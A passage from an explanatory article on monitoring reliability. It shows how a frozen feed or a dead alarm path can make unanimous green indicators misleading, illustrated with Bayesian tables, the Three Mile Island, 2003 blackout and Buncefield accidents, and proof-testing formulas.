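The same calculation works for the panel. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the data feed has frozen with every light green, and that this is equally likely whether or not the system is healthy. A panel of 100 lights can then be all green in four ways:

| System | Feed | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Working | 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.95^100 | 0.0053 |
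| Healthy | Frozen | 0.9 × 0.01 | 0.0090 |
| Unhealthy | Working | 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.60^100 | almost 0 |
| Unhealthy | Frozen | 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.0010 |

These add up to 0.0153. The two healthy rows make up 0.0143 of that, so the probability of health is 0.0143 / 0.0153, or about 93.5 per cent. The two frozen rows add up to 0.0100, so the probability of a frozen feed is about 65 per cent.

| Lights, all green | Healthy, if the feed can't freeze | Healthy, with a 1% chance of a frozen feed | Chance that the feed is frozen |
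|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 1.8% |
| 50 | over 99.99% | 98.7% | 12.7% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 93.5% | 65.5% |
| 200 | over 99.99% | 90.0% | 99.7% |

An all-green panel raises the team's confidence most when it has 13 lights. A panel of 100 green lights raises it about as much as a single green light does, and a panel of 200 barely raises it.

On the larger panels, one red light would be stronger evidence of a healthy system than an all-green panel, because it would show that the feed was live. If the feed is live, 99 green lights out of 100 make it nearly certain that the system is healthy. On a panel of ten, one red light lowers the probability that the system is healthy from 99.7 to 98.6 per cent, because a frozen feed is an unlikely explanation for ten green lights. The switch from lowering the probability to raising it comes at 14 lights. In practice,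 a feed may freeze for only half the panel, so a red light in one half doesn't prove that the other half is live.

A panel of 100 lights is still at least as informative as a panel of ten. The small panel is all green about 54 per cent of the time, and the large one only about 1.5 per cent. Usually the large panel shows a few red lights, which prove that the feed is working, so the green lights can be trusted. When all 100 are green, someone who looked at just ten would feel surer than someone who looked at them all, but only because they hadn't seen the other 90 green lights, which are evidence that something is wrong with the feed.

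### Quiet panels and noisy ones

The fall in confidence depends on healthy lights showing red fairly often. In the example, each healthy light shows red 5 per cent of the time, which would be intolerable on most dashboards. The next table changes only that figure.

| Lights, all green | Healthy lights red 5% of the time | Red 1% of the time | Red 0.01% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
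| 100 | 93.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

When each light is green 99.99 per cent of the time, confidence in each one barely falls, because a healthy system should produce an all-green panel. At the shop's 1 per cent false alarm rate, the team can still be 99.2 per cent confident in each of 200 green lights, with about an 8 per cent chance that the feed is frozen.

On a noisy panel, an occasional false alarm incidentally shows that the feed is still working. Reducing false alarms also reduces this evidence, but a heartbeat signal can replace it without alerting anyone.

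A frozen feed can also leave the panel all green. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the system is unhealthy and the feed is frozen, and adding lights on the same feed doesn't reduce it. In this example, nearly all the benefit of adding lights comes from the first 15 or so. After that, the team would gain more by making the feed less likely to freeze.

### When confidence falls below its starting point

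In the examples so far, confidence falls back towards its starting point but not below it. The starting point is 90 per cent for the panel and 50 per cent for the pot and the line-up. If the feed is frozen, the lights are no evidence that the system is working, but they are no evidence that it is broken either.

This changes if the shared fault is more common when the system is in trouble, which is likely on a dashboard because an overload that slows the shop may also delay its monitoring data. Gunn and colleagues note that if 80 per cent of contaminated pots were British, the probability of a British origin would settle at 80 per cent instead of 50. Similarly, if the feed freezes 1 per cent of the time when the system is healthy and 5 per cent of the time when it isn't, 200 green lights lower the probability that the system is healthy from 90 per cent to 64.

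*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) describes how passing software tests can lower confidence in a system. An imaginary expert is 99.6 per cent sure that a safety system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. After the system passes all 17,921 tests, the expert's confidence in that claim falls to 66.8 per cent.

The explanation lies in the test oracle, whatever decides if each test result is correct. A defective oracle might pass everything. In this example, a defective oracle often comes with a wrong specification, and software built to a wrong specification is likely to be unreliable. The perfect record raises the probability of a defective oracle from 0.6 per cent to 47 per cent, and the probability that the oracle and the specification are both wrong from 0.4 per cent to 33 per cent. Littlewood and Wright searched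 by computer for cases like this, and take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs that would produce one.

Confidence can also fall and then recover. Gunn and colleagues consider a contaminated pot on which the test still works, but less well. The first run of positive results suggests contamination and lowers confidence, but enough further positive results raise it again, because even a poor test is informative when repeated often enough. A panel could behave this way if a shared fault made its lights less sensitive without freezing them.

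### Where the numbers come from

The statistician Andrew Gelman objected to the line-up example in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Too good to be true*. He did not believe a news report's claim that witnesses' verdict becomes no better than a guess as more of them agree. He suspected that the result depended heavily on an assumption of independence, and he saw no data on line-ups in the paper. He found the mathematics interesting and of some relevance to real problems, but it disturbed him that people so readily assumed it applied to particular cases.

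This criticism of the line-up example is fair, but not quite right about the data. Gunn and colleagues took the error rates for fair line-ups from an experiment with a simulated crime. But they assumed that 1 per cent of line-ups are biased and that a witness viewing a biased line-up has a 90 per cent chance of picking the suspect, and these two figures produce the paradox. They also treated every line-up as either perfectly fair or heavily biased, though they acknowledge that real bias comes in degrees.

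How much confidence falls as a panel grows depends on how independent its lights are. Suppose healthy lights show red 5 per cent of the time, but always all at once. A healthy panel with a live feed would then be all green 95 per cent of the time, whether it had ten lights or 1,000, and confidence wouldn't fall as the panel grew. Real panels lie somewhere between this and full independence, so the table for the frozen feed shows close to the worst case for its false alarm rate.

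One of Gelman's readers pointed out that witnesses can all make the same mistake even if none of them did anything wrong. If the suspect has one striking feature, they may all pick him for it. Another reader imagined 100 witnesses who had all seen only blond hair. Dashboard lights can share a weakness in the same way. Fifty "payments" lights that test only whether a server responds would all miss declined cards, even though each worked as designed.

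People can often measure how common a shared fault is, which is the best reply to Gelman. Gunn and colleagues do so in their last example. Encryption software needs large prime numbers, and a standard test catches a number that isn't prime at least three times in four. Running the test 64 times should reduce the chance of accepting one to 1 in 2^128. But a cosmic ray can flip a bit of the program in memory, and the program may then accept every number it tests.

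Field data from Google suggest that about 8 per cent of memory modules have an error in a given year. From this rate, Gunn and colleagues calculate that if a program stays in memory for a month, the chance that one critical bit has flipped is about 2.6 in 10 trillion. That is more than 2^80 times the chance of error calculated from the test alone. Error-correcting memory can reduce this risk, but repeating the test can't.

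### Estimating shared faults on a panel

A dashboard team can estimate how often its own feeds freeze by recording every freeze it finds. A feed that freezes on 1 per cent of days has about a 5 per cent chance of going 300 days without a freeze, so the team needs about 300 freeze-free days to have good evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. Somebody also has to check each day that the data are fresh, because a freeze that nobody notices goes unrecorded.

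An unusually long run of green lights can be evidence that the monitoring has failed. Gunn and colleagues recommend that a rule for accepting strong agreement also set an upper limit, beyond which agreement counts as a sign of failure. The shop averages two false alarms a day. If they are independent, the chance that all 200 lights stay green for three days in a row is less than one in 400, so three days without an alarm would be a good reason to inspect the feed. If false alarms come in clusters, long all-green runs are more common, and the team would have to set the limit from its own history.

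In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) give a baseline for how much disagreement to expect. They study people who ask several AI systems the same yes-or-no question, but the mathematics also applies to jurors and sensors. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers will dissent 61 per cent of the time.

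Sasahara and colleagues use the term "dissent deficit" for the shortfall when recorded votes contain less disagreement than this. A deficit suggests that the advisers share something, but only after we allow for other causes, such as easy questions and advisers of unequal accuracy. They also warn that we can't yet tell how strong the dependence is from the size of the deficit. The same caution applies to a panel with too few red lights, because its lights may simply be accurate.

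Records of wrong answers are more direct evidence of shared faults. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an evaluation by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Someone who treated two models' agreement as two separate pieces of evidence would be overconfident.

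Members of a panel can also lose their independence by talking to each other. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), the majority of a panel gave a wrong verdict on 24 candidates before any debate, and 16 of those verdicts were split. After three rounds of debate, the majority was wrong on 22, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous. Accuracy rose only from 91.8 to 92.4 per cent, but the disagreement that had flagged most of the errors was gone. A dashboard would lose the same warning if its designer adjusted each light to agree more closely with its neighbours.

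People don't seem to be good at spotting agreement that should worry them. *Too good to be true* (Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas, 2020) describes a planned online experiment in which participants saw red or blue signals and decided, alone or in groups of three, whether the true state was red or blue. The signals could be correlated, depending on the true state, so too much evidence for one side could mislead. In the published results, which have the same title, participants performed poorly overall, and groups did about as well as individuals. Having a second person check an all-green dashboard may therefore help less than a team expects, unless one of the two knows to ask whether the feed is live.

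### When weak support lowers belief

Favourable evidence can also reduce belief in another way, which is easy to confuse with this one. In the weak evidence effect, described by Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman in 2011, people become less confident in a claim after hearing one weak point in its favour. One of their questions asked, in effect, how likely the Republicans were to win the US House of Representatives in 2010, given that a newspaper had endorsed one Republican candidate in Colorado (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2013). *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* reports that, with questions like this, people who read the weak evidence gave lower estimates than people who didn't, even though others who saw that evidence by itself rated it as favourable.

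In the pot and panel examples, the first few results raise confidence, and it falls only after many agree. This fall follows from the probabilities, so a perfect reasoner would also become less confident. By contrast, the weak evidence effect can appear after a single item. It concerns what people actually believe, and Fernbach and his colleagues regarded it as a lapse in reasoning.

Weak evidence for a claim can reasonably lower confidence in it. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) ran a game with 723 people in which a contestant saw five sticks hidden from the judge, each between one and nine inches long, and chose one to show. Some contestants won if the judge decided that the sticks averaged more than five inches, and others won if the judge decided on less. A contestant arguing for "longer" who shows a six-inch stick probably has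 no longer stick to show.

About two-thirds of participants expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these participants acted as judges and saw a weak stick, their belief in the contestant's claim averaged 34.7, on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other participants averaged 50.1. So weak evidence backfired only among people who thought the contestant would have shown something stronger if it existed.

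Chikina and Pegden (2022), in *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence*, show that a similar inference can apply to published research, even when nobody is arguing a case. Their example is a museum with many blurry photographs of a legendary animal and no clear one. Each blurry photograph is slight evidence that the animal exists, but it is also a sign that many people have gone looking with cameras. If the animal were real, one of them should have taken a good picture by now. In their model, when there is enough uncertainty about how hard people have looked, each additional piece of weak evidence makes the claim less likely.

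The people who build a dashboard sometimes select what it shows in order to persuade. A supplier's public status page might have 50 green lights for servers that respond, but no figure for how many customers' requests succeeded. The supplier almost certainly has that figure and would probably publish it if it were good, so a customer has some reason to be suspicious even if all 50 lights are accurate. The shop's team has no such reason to doubt its own panel, because it knows that most of the lights were added after something broke.

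## Indicators that stayed normal while the system failed

A panel can look normal during a fault for reasons other than a frozen feed, and official reports on three accidents describe several. The accidents occurred at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a power company's control room in Ohio and the Buncefield oil depot. Each involved a failure at a different point between the actual condition and the indicator, and each time the people on duty believed a display, or the absence of an alarm, while the system was failing.

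### Three Mile Island: a light for the command

In the reactor at Three Mile Island, pumps pushed water through the hot core under enough pressure to stop it boiling. A tank called the pressurizer maintained the pressure, and a relief valve on top of it opened if the pressure rose too far. Just after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied the plant's steam generators stopped, so the generators could no longer carry away enough heat. The reactor's water heated up, the pressure rose and the relief valve opened. After eight seconds the reactor shut down automatically. Five seconds later, with the pressure falling, the valve should have closed, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes while cooling water escaped.

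The control panel's light for this valve showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979). The operators assumed that the valve had closed. The light correctly indicated the signal, so testing the lamp and its wiring would not have revealed a problem.

The operators drew a second wrong conclusion from an accurate reading. They used the pressurizer's water level to judge how much water was in the whole cooling system, and that level was rising. But water was boiling in the reactor, and the steam pushed the remaining water up into the pressurizer, so the level rose even as the reactor was losing the water that covered its core.

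Emergency pumps had started automatically, adding about 3,800 litres of water a minute. The operators had been trained not to let the system fill completely, because that would make the pressure hard to control. Within a few minutes, one of them shut off one pump and cut the other's flow to less than 380 litres a minute. The Commission found that the core would have escaped damage if the pumps had kept running, even with the valve stuck open, so the valve light doesn't fully explain the damage.

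### Clues the operators explained away

The temperature of the drain pipe below the valve was the best check on the light. Under one emergency procedure, a pipe temperature of 200°F meant the valve was open. Another required operators to close the backup (block) valve at 130°F. During the accident the pipe reached 285°F (141°C).

But the pipe was usually hot, because the relief valve or another one nearby had been leaking slightly. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, later found readings of about 198°F in old logs and remembered some just over 200°F. On the morning of the accident he thought the pipe was still hot from the valve's brief, normal opening. Because the pipe exceeded the procedure's limit on ordinary days, a reading above the limit was no longer a useful warning. The temperature that morning was still well above its usual level, but an operator could have seen this only by comparing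 it with the pipe's past readings instead of the limit.

The open valve caused other clues. The pressure was falling while the pressurizer level rose, a combination that George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, told the Commission he had never seen. At 4.11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the reactor building. An operator then learned that the sump held more than six feet of water, and recommended turning off its pumps because he didn't know where the water was coming from.

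The operators also had more than 100 alarms to deal with in the first few minutes. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," one of them, Craig Faust, told the President's Commission. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than two hours behind and at one point jammed. The Commission also notes a shift supervisor's testimony that, even before the accident, there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room.

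Even fifty more lights wired to the same command would have shown the same thing as the first. A switch on the valve could have shown its position, and a flow meter in the drain pipe could have shown the leak. The operators also lacked a display that combined two readings they already had, pressure and temperature, to show that the water was turning to steam.

A better valve light alone might not have prevented the accident, since the operators had several other independent clues and found innocent explanations for some of them. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island put much of the blame on training and procedures. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also interfered with the emergency water supply, but the reactor was at only 9 per cent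 power and they closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. A senior engineer at the company warned colleagues that the same mistake could be very serious elsewhere. Thirteen months after his memorandum, when the Three Mile Island accident happened, the operators there had still received no new instructions.

### FirstEnergy: no alarms because the alarms had stopped

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in northern Ohio, on lines run by FirstEnergy. The company's control room used software that raised an alarm when equipment on the grid changed state. That afternoon the software stopped working, and the operators didn't know.

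The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives enough detail for a fairly exact timeline. AEP, in the table, is a neighbouring power company.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.14 | Alarms stop |
| 2.19–2.25 | Callers and FirstEnergy operators discuss the failure of three remote consoles |
| 2.27 | The Star–South Canton line, shared with AEP, disconnects and reconnects |
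| 2.32 | Scheduling staff mention that totals on their screens are not updating |
| 2.54–3.08 | IT staff work on the servers and restart the main one |
| 3.05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 3.32 | The Hanna–Juniper line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 3.41 | Star–South Canton touches a tree again and disconnects for good |
| 3.42 | A control room operator tells IT staff about the alarm problem |
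| 4.05 | The Sammis–Star line disconnects, and the failures soon spread far beyond Ohio |

The alarm software had been down for 88 minutes when the operator reported it, and all three lines that hit trees were already out of service. None of the three had carried more than its emergency rating, and Harding–Chamberlin was at only 44 per cent of its rating. Working alarms could have alerted the operators to the first failure an hour before Sammis–Star failed, though they could not have kept the lines out of the trees.

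One operator's log has an entry at 2.14 about the loss of alarms. The Task Force could not tell whether he wrote it at the time or added it later, and found no sign that he mentioned it to anyone else in the control room.

The fault came to light mostly through phone calls. AEP called about the brief disconnection at 2.27, but a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the information as inaccurate or irrelevant to his system without looking into why it differed from what his own tools showed. A nuclear plant called about what looked like line failures nearby, and the regional grid coordinator called about a possible overload. When AEP reported that a major line had disconnected and stayed off, the operator finally compared the report with the actual state of the circuit breakers.

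The operator understandably trusted his own system over a stranger's call. On most days a control room with no alarms has no serious trouble, and he had no sign that this day was different. He needed to know whether the alarm software was running, but he couldn't tell that from the absence of alarms.

### A restarted server and a flooded neighbour

The IT staff could have found the fault at 3.08, when they finished restarting the main server. They would have known that losing both servers at once meant losing the alarms, but the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no sign that they told the operators. According to FirstEnergy, they didn't know that the alarm software was still not working after the restart. A green "server running" light would have been accurate, but it would probably have made matters worse.

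By the time the operators knew the alarms had failed, they had few good options. The IT staff discussed a complete restart with them that afternoon, but the operators considered the grid too precarious. A restart would have left them with even less information while it ran, and they didn't know how long it would take. Late that night, FirstEnergy and General Electric, which supported the software, worked out that only a complete restart could have fixed the alarms.

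FirstEnergy's operators missed the failure because they had no alarms. The regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO, could have been a second source. Its system received signals that FirstEnergy's breakers had opened, but the alarms named only the breaker, so an operator had to look up which line it belonged to. Around 3 p.m., another of the coordinator's tools was showing several hundred warnings about what could happen if more equipment failed. The coordinator did not discover that the Harding–Chamberlin line had disconnected until that evening.

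More alarms of the same kind would not have helped at FirstEnergy, because the same failed software would have had to process them all. The operators needed a source of information that didn't depend on that software, or a heartbeat signal to show that it was running. They had direct readings from some equipment but didn't monitor them because they thought the alarms were working.

Whether the operators should have found the silence suspicious depends on how often alarms normally sounded in their control room. If alarms arrive independently at an average rate of *r* an hour, the chance of hearing none for *t* hours is e^(−*rt*). At six alarms an hour, the chance of an 88-minute silence is about 1 in 6,600. At one an hour, it is 23 per cent, so the silence would not be unusual.

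Two accounts of the blackout differ in how much they attribute to the software. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, on the investigation's early findings, describes a nonworking alarm that left operators unaware that three lines were out. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the body that set the industry's reliability rules, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and attributes the blackout to the decisions, actions and inaction of people and organisations. The two accounts are compatible, because software will sometimes stop and people decide whether operators will be able to tell when it does.

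### Buncefield: a gauge that stuck every week

The gauge on Tank 912 at Buncefield stuck 14 times between 31 August and 11 December 2005, according to the COMAH Competent Authority. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. At other times they called in the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, but nobody properly identified the cause.

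Each of these fixes made the reading correct again, but also removed the evidence of the fault. Supervisors logged only some of the faults, and the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge was sticking. A supervisor who had freed it once might reasonably have considered it a minor nuisance. Sticking 14 times in 15 weeks was a more serious problem, but no one had the full count.

A stuck gauge is dangerous because its last reading is still plausible. The pipeline had been delivering 550 cubic metres an hour. At that rate, about 1.4 million litres, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity, would have flowed in between the gauge sticking and the overflow, while the figure on the screen stayed the same.

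A flow reading from the pipeline could have exposed the error. If petrol is flowing in and the level isn't rising, either the gauge is wrong or petrol is leaving as fast as it arrives. A depot tank can supply road tankers while it is filling, so an unchanging level doesn't prove there is a fault. But supervisors couldn't compare the level with the flow for this pipeline, because they had no display showing whether it was running or how fast. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level didn't match the filling data.

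The supervisors had devised their own check, a small alarm clock they sometimes set to remind them when a tank was nearly full. It had the advantage of not depending on the gauge, but they had to know the flow rate to set it correctly.

They were also unlikely to notice that the number had stopped changing. The system's only screen could fully show just one tank at a time, and that night the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four others.

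More alarms on the same gauge would have been as useless as the three it already had. A second gauge might well have helped, provided it didn't stick at the same time and something compared the two readings. Once the first gauge stuck, the readings would have diverged, giving operators a reason to investigate even if nobody could tell which was right.

### The missing padlock

The high-level switch on Tank 912 worked independently of the gauge. When the tank's floating lid rose far enough, it would lift a hanging weight, which would set off an alarm and the automatic shutdown.

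The switch had a test lever. When the lever was horizontal, the switch worked normally. Raising the lever set off the alarm as if the tank were full. Lowering it was useful only on switches that detected a low level. On a high-level switch like the one on Tank 912, lowering the lever disabled the switch.

A padlock was supposed to hold the lever in the horizontal position. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, did not make this clear to its customers, and Motherwell's staff seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering. They installed the switch without it. After the periodic tests, the testers left the lever either in the disabled position or free to fall into it.

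The switch could therefore pass a test and stop working as soon as the test ended. The COMAH Competent Authority found that the switch's design, installation and maintenance gave a false sense of security. Staff had some reason to trust a device that sounded its alarm whenever they tested it, but the result applied only while somebody held up the lever. TAV later added a pin to stop the lever from dropping below horizontal.

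One supervisor had asked for a backup switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable. He was right to worry, but a second switch of the same design, fitted by the same contractor and tested the same way, would probably have ended up with its lever down too. The site had also grown used to running tanks without a working switch. The previous switch on Tank 912 was known to be broken in early April 2004, but the tank stayed in use and a new switch wasn't fitted until July. A busy neighbouring tank had run for at least nine months without one.

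Having two protections may have made each fault seem less urgent. People more easily tolerate a gauge that sticks once a week when a switch will stop the filling anyway, or a missing switch when the gauge has three alarms. For part of the time the depot had neither protection working, although it needed at least one.

### Four kinds of silent failure

A silent failure is an instrument fault that changes nothing the operator can see. The three accidents included four kinds of silent failure, each of which could also occur on the online shop's panel.

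| Kind | Case | What people saw | In the online shop | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity measured | Valve light at Three Mile Island | An accurate report of something else | "Payments" is green because the server responds, though it declines every card | Measuring the result itself |
| Stuck or stale value | Tank gauge at Buncefield | A plausible reading that didn't change | The disk light still uses last Tuesday's figure | A related reading that should change too, or the time of the last update |
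| Dead alarm path | Alarm software at FirstEnergy | No alarms | The program that sends alerts has crashed | A heartbeat |
| Backup disabled | High-level switch at Buncefield | Nothing, until they needed it | Someone muted an alert for maintenance and forgot to turn it back on | A proof test, and a check afterwards that the backup is back in service |

The first kind fits the definition only loosely, because nothing in the instrument has broken. From the day it was installed, the valve light would have misled operators whenever the valve failed to respond to a command. Because the flaw is present from the start, this kind is also the easiest to find in advance. A team can list what each sensor on its panel actually measures without waiting for anything to fail. The other three kinds begin after installation, so a panel that was once sound can later become misleading.

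A second light driven by the same command, or another alarm sent through the same software, can't reveal that the first is wrong, but a second gauge can if the two fail independently. A second backup is worth having if a mistake in installing or testing the first won't also disable the second.

Three Mile Island also had a disabled backup, but that failure doesn't belong in the table because the panel showed it correctly. Closed valves kept emergency water from the steam generators for the first eight minutes, and two lights showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the delay did not significantly affect the outcome, though it added to the confusion. The commission could not establish why the valves were closed, but one likely explanation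 is that nobody had reopened them after a routine test two days earlier.

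## How to test the instruments themselves

A silent failure lasts until somebody finds it or, as at Buncefield, until people need the instrument and it doesn't respond. Regular tests limit how long a failed indicator can keep showing green. But testing takes time, and each indicator gets less of it on a larger panel.

### How long a light stays dead

A proof test shows whether an instrument would still respond to the condition it is meant to detect. Suppose a light fails silently *f* times a year on average, and the team tests it every *T* years and repairs it immediately if it has failed.

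The chance that the light fails between two tests is about *f* × *T*. The failure is equally likely to come at any point between them, so on average it comes halfway through and the light stays dead for *T*/2. Multiplying these gives the average dead time per interval, and dividing by *T* gives the share of time for which the light is dead:

*f* × *T* / 2

If a light fails once in ten years and the team tests it once a year, it is dead about 5 per cent of the time, so a fault that arises at a random moment has about a 5 per cent chance of occurring while the light is dead.

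Engineers use this formula for emergency shutdown systems under IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety equipment. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive it by averaging the exact chance of failure over the interval, which gives

1 − (1 − e^(−*fT*)) / (*fT*)

The short formula is accurate only if failures are rare compared with tests. When *fT* is 0.1, it gives 5 per cent, close to the exact answer of 4.8 per cent, but when *fT* is 1, it gives 50 per cent instead of 37.

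HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, a note from Britain's safety regulator, gives further conditions. Repairs must be quick compared with the interval between tests. Real emergencies must be much rarer than tests, because otherwise an emergency will probably reveal a dead instrument before a test does.

The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, which the 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) calls a useful approximation. This assumption suits a dashboard less well, because a software light is most likely to break when somebody changes the code. The shop's team should test each light on a schedule and after every change that affects it.

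Most proof tests find nothing, so they are easy to cut. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a component that fails silently about once in 57 years. If tested yearly, it would pass about 56 times before its first failure. A site with 25 such components would find a failed one roughly every second year, so the whole site's results are a much better basis for judging whether the tests are worthwhile.

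### A fixed number of tests

Now suppose the shop's team can afford *B* tests a year and spreads them evenly over *N* lights. Each light gets a test every *N*/*B* years. Putting this in place of *T* gives the share of time for which each light is dead:

*f* × *N* / (2*B*)

The table assumes one silent failure per light every ten years and 100 tests a year. The last two columns come from the exact formula.

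| Lights | Time between tests of one light | Share of time each light is dead | Dead lights at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 weeks | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| 20 | 10 weeks | 1.0% | 0.2 |
| 50 | 6 months | 2.5% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 1 year | 4.8% | 4.8 |
| 200 | 2 years | 9.4% | 19 |

The same database light deserves less trust on the panel of 200 than on the panel of 20 because the team checks it a tenth as often. The number of dead lights grows roughly with the square of the panel's size, because a larger panel has more lights that can fail and each failure lasts longer.

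In the earlier example, a working light missed one fault in ten. Including the time when it is dead, it would catch 89 per cent of faults on the panel of 20 and 82 per cent on the panel of 200. If the condition it monitors is abnormal one day in 1,000, the chance that a green light is hiding a fault rises from about one in 9,000 on the smaller panel to one in 5,400 on the larger. This difference hardly matters on an ordinary day, but when a fault occurs, the light on the larger panel is noticeably less likely to turn red.

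The result depends on the budget staying fixed. A team that added tests in proportion to lights could check each light as often as before, but going from 20 lights to 200 would require 1,000 tests a year. That is realistic if a computer can run the tests, but not if each one takes an engineer an hour.

A team can also spread its tests unevenly. To minimise the total expected harm from dead lights, the number of tests for each light should be proportional to the square root of the product of its failure rate and the harm a missed fault would do. Suppose 20 of the shop's lights matter 100 times as much as the other 180. Each of the 20 should then get ten times as many tests as each of the others, or one about every four and a half months. The 20 would be dead 1.9 per cent of the time instead of 9.4 per cent, while the other 180 would be dead 17 per cent of the time. The team could reasonably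 ask whether those 180 belong on the panel.

### What each kind of test can reach

Most tests exercise only part of the chain from sensor to display.

| Method | Faults it finds | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp test: turn every light red | A dead lamp, or a tile that can't change colour | Anything before the display |
| Third state: turn grey when readings stop | A broken or frozen data path | A gauge that keeps sending the same wrong value |
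| Heartbeat | A monitoring program that has stopped | A running program with a wrong limit |
| Always-firing test alert | A break between the alarm software and the person's phone | Dead sensors, and wrong limits on other alerts |
| End-to-end proof test | Any fault that stops this condition from producing this alert | Faults that begin after the test |
| Comparison with a different kind of instrument | A stuck, drifting or misleading reading | Faults that affect both instruments |

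The light turns grey, the third state, if the latest reading is older than, say, three times the usual gap between readings. Each reading carries the time the sensor took it. If a server instead adds the time when it passes the reading on, an old reading will look new. The web page also has to check the age itself, because a page that has lost its connection can't be told to turn grey.

With a heartbeat, the monitor sends a signal every minute to a receiver on another machine, which raises an alarm if none arrives for five minutes. At FirstEnergy, this could have alerted the operators to the dead alarm software at about 2.19 instead of 3.42. But the signal would have had to come from the alarm software itself, because the restarted server could have sent heartbeats while the alarm software was still dead.

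An always-firing test alert avoids this mistake. The team writes a rule whose condition is always true, so the system sends an alert every few minutes by the same route as a real one. An outside service receives these alerts and phones somebody only when they stop. Nobody has to look at them, and they test the whole route except the sensor and the real alert's own rule.

Lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) call automatic checks like these diagnostic tests. By definition, diagnostic tests detect only some faults, so proof tests have to find the rest.

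HSE gives an example of how much a partial test can do. A safety valve has to close in an emergency, but the plant can test it fully only during a shutdown every four years. Between shutdowns, staff can move it part of the way. HSE made up these failure rates for illustration:

| Failure | Rate per year | Does the partial test find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Solenoid doesn't release | 0.005 | Yes |
| Valve sticks open | 0.004 | Yes |
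| Valve doesn't close fully | 0.001 | No |
| Other | 0.006 | No |

With only the full test, the valve would fail to work 3.2 per cent of the time (0.016 × 4 / 2). Adding a partial test every three months reduces this to 1.5 per cent. Even an hourly partial test couldn't reduce it below 1.4 per cent, because that much comes from failures the partial test can't find.

Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021), from a maker of control systems, writes the same idea as a formula. If a test finds a share *c* of failures, and the rest stay hidden for the instrument's whole life of *L* years, the instrument is dead for this share of the time:

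*c* × *f* × *T* / 2 + (1 − *c*) × *f* × *L* / 2

Suppose a daily automatic check finds 80 per cent of the faults on the shop's 200 lights, and the team still runs 100 full tests a year. Each light is then dead about 2 per cent of the time, down from 9.4 per cent without the automatic check. If the team dropped the full tests because of the automatic check, each light would be dead 5 per cent of the time over a panel life of five years, and nobody would know which lights were dead.

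An end-to-end test starts by creating the condition itself or the closest safe imitation. To test the light for declined cards, an engineer could place a batch of orders with test cards that the payment service always refuses. The engineer then checks that the light turns red, that the alert reaches the person on call, and that the light returns to green when the test orders stop. Finally, the engineer confirms that the alert is switched on again, which the testers at Buncefield failed to do with the high-level switch.

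Comparing two different instruments tests them continuously. The shop could compare the orders in its database with the payments the bank reports for the same hour. A large gap means something is wrong with the orders, the payments or one of the counts, and somebody has to find out which. Like any other alert, the comparison needs a limit, so it will also raise false alarms, for instance when a payment made at 2:59 appears in the bank's figures for the next hour.

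### Planting faults on purpose

None of these methods shows whether a person would notice a fault that takes judgement to recognise, such as a small bump on a graph. A seeded fault can show this. Somebody plants a known, harmless fault or example and checks whether the monitor, or the person watching it, detects it. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, note that the idea predates its use in airports, citing a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about planted signals for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

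A team can also use planted faults to estimate how many real ones it misses. Suppose the shop's team plants 20 faults in a year and catches 16 of them, or 80 per cent. It also catches 12 real faults that year. If real faults are as easy to catch as planted ones, there were about 15 real faults and the team missed three. If it catches only 60 per cent of real faults, there were 20 and it missed eight. The estimate therefore depends on how closely planted faults resemble real ones, which researchers have measured in airport security and in software.

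### False bombs in real luggage

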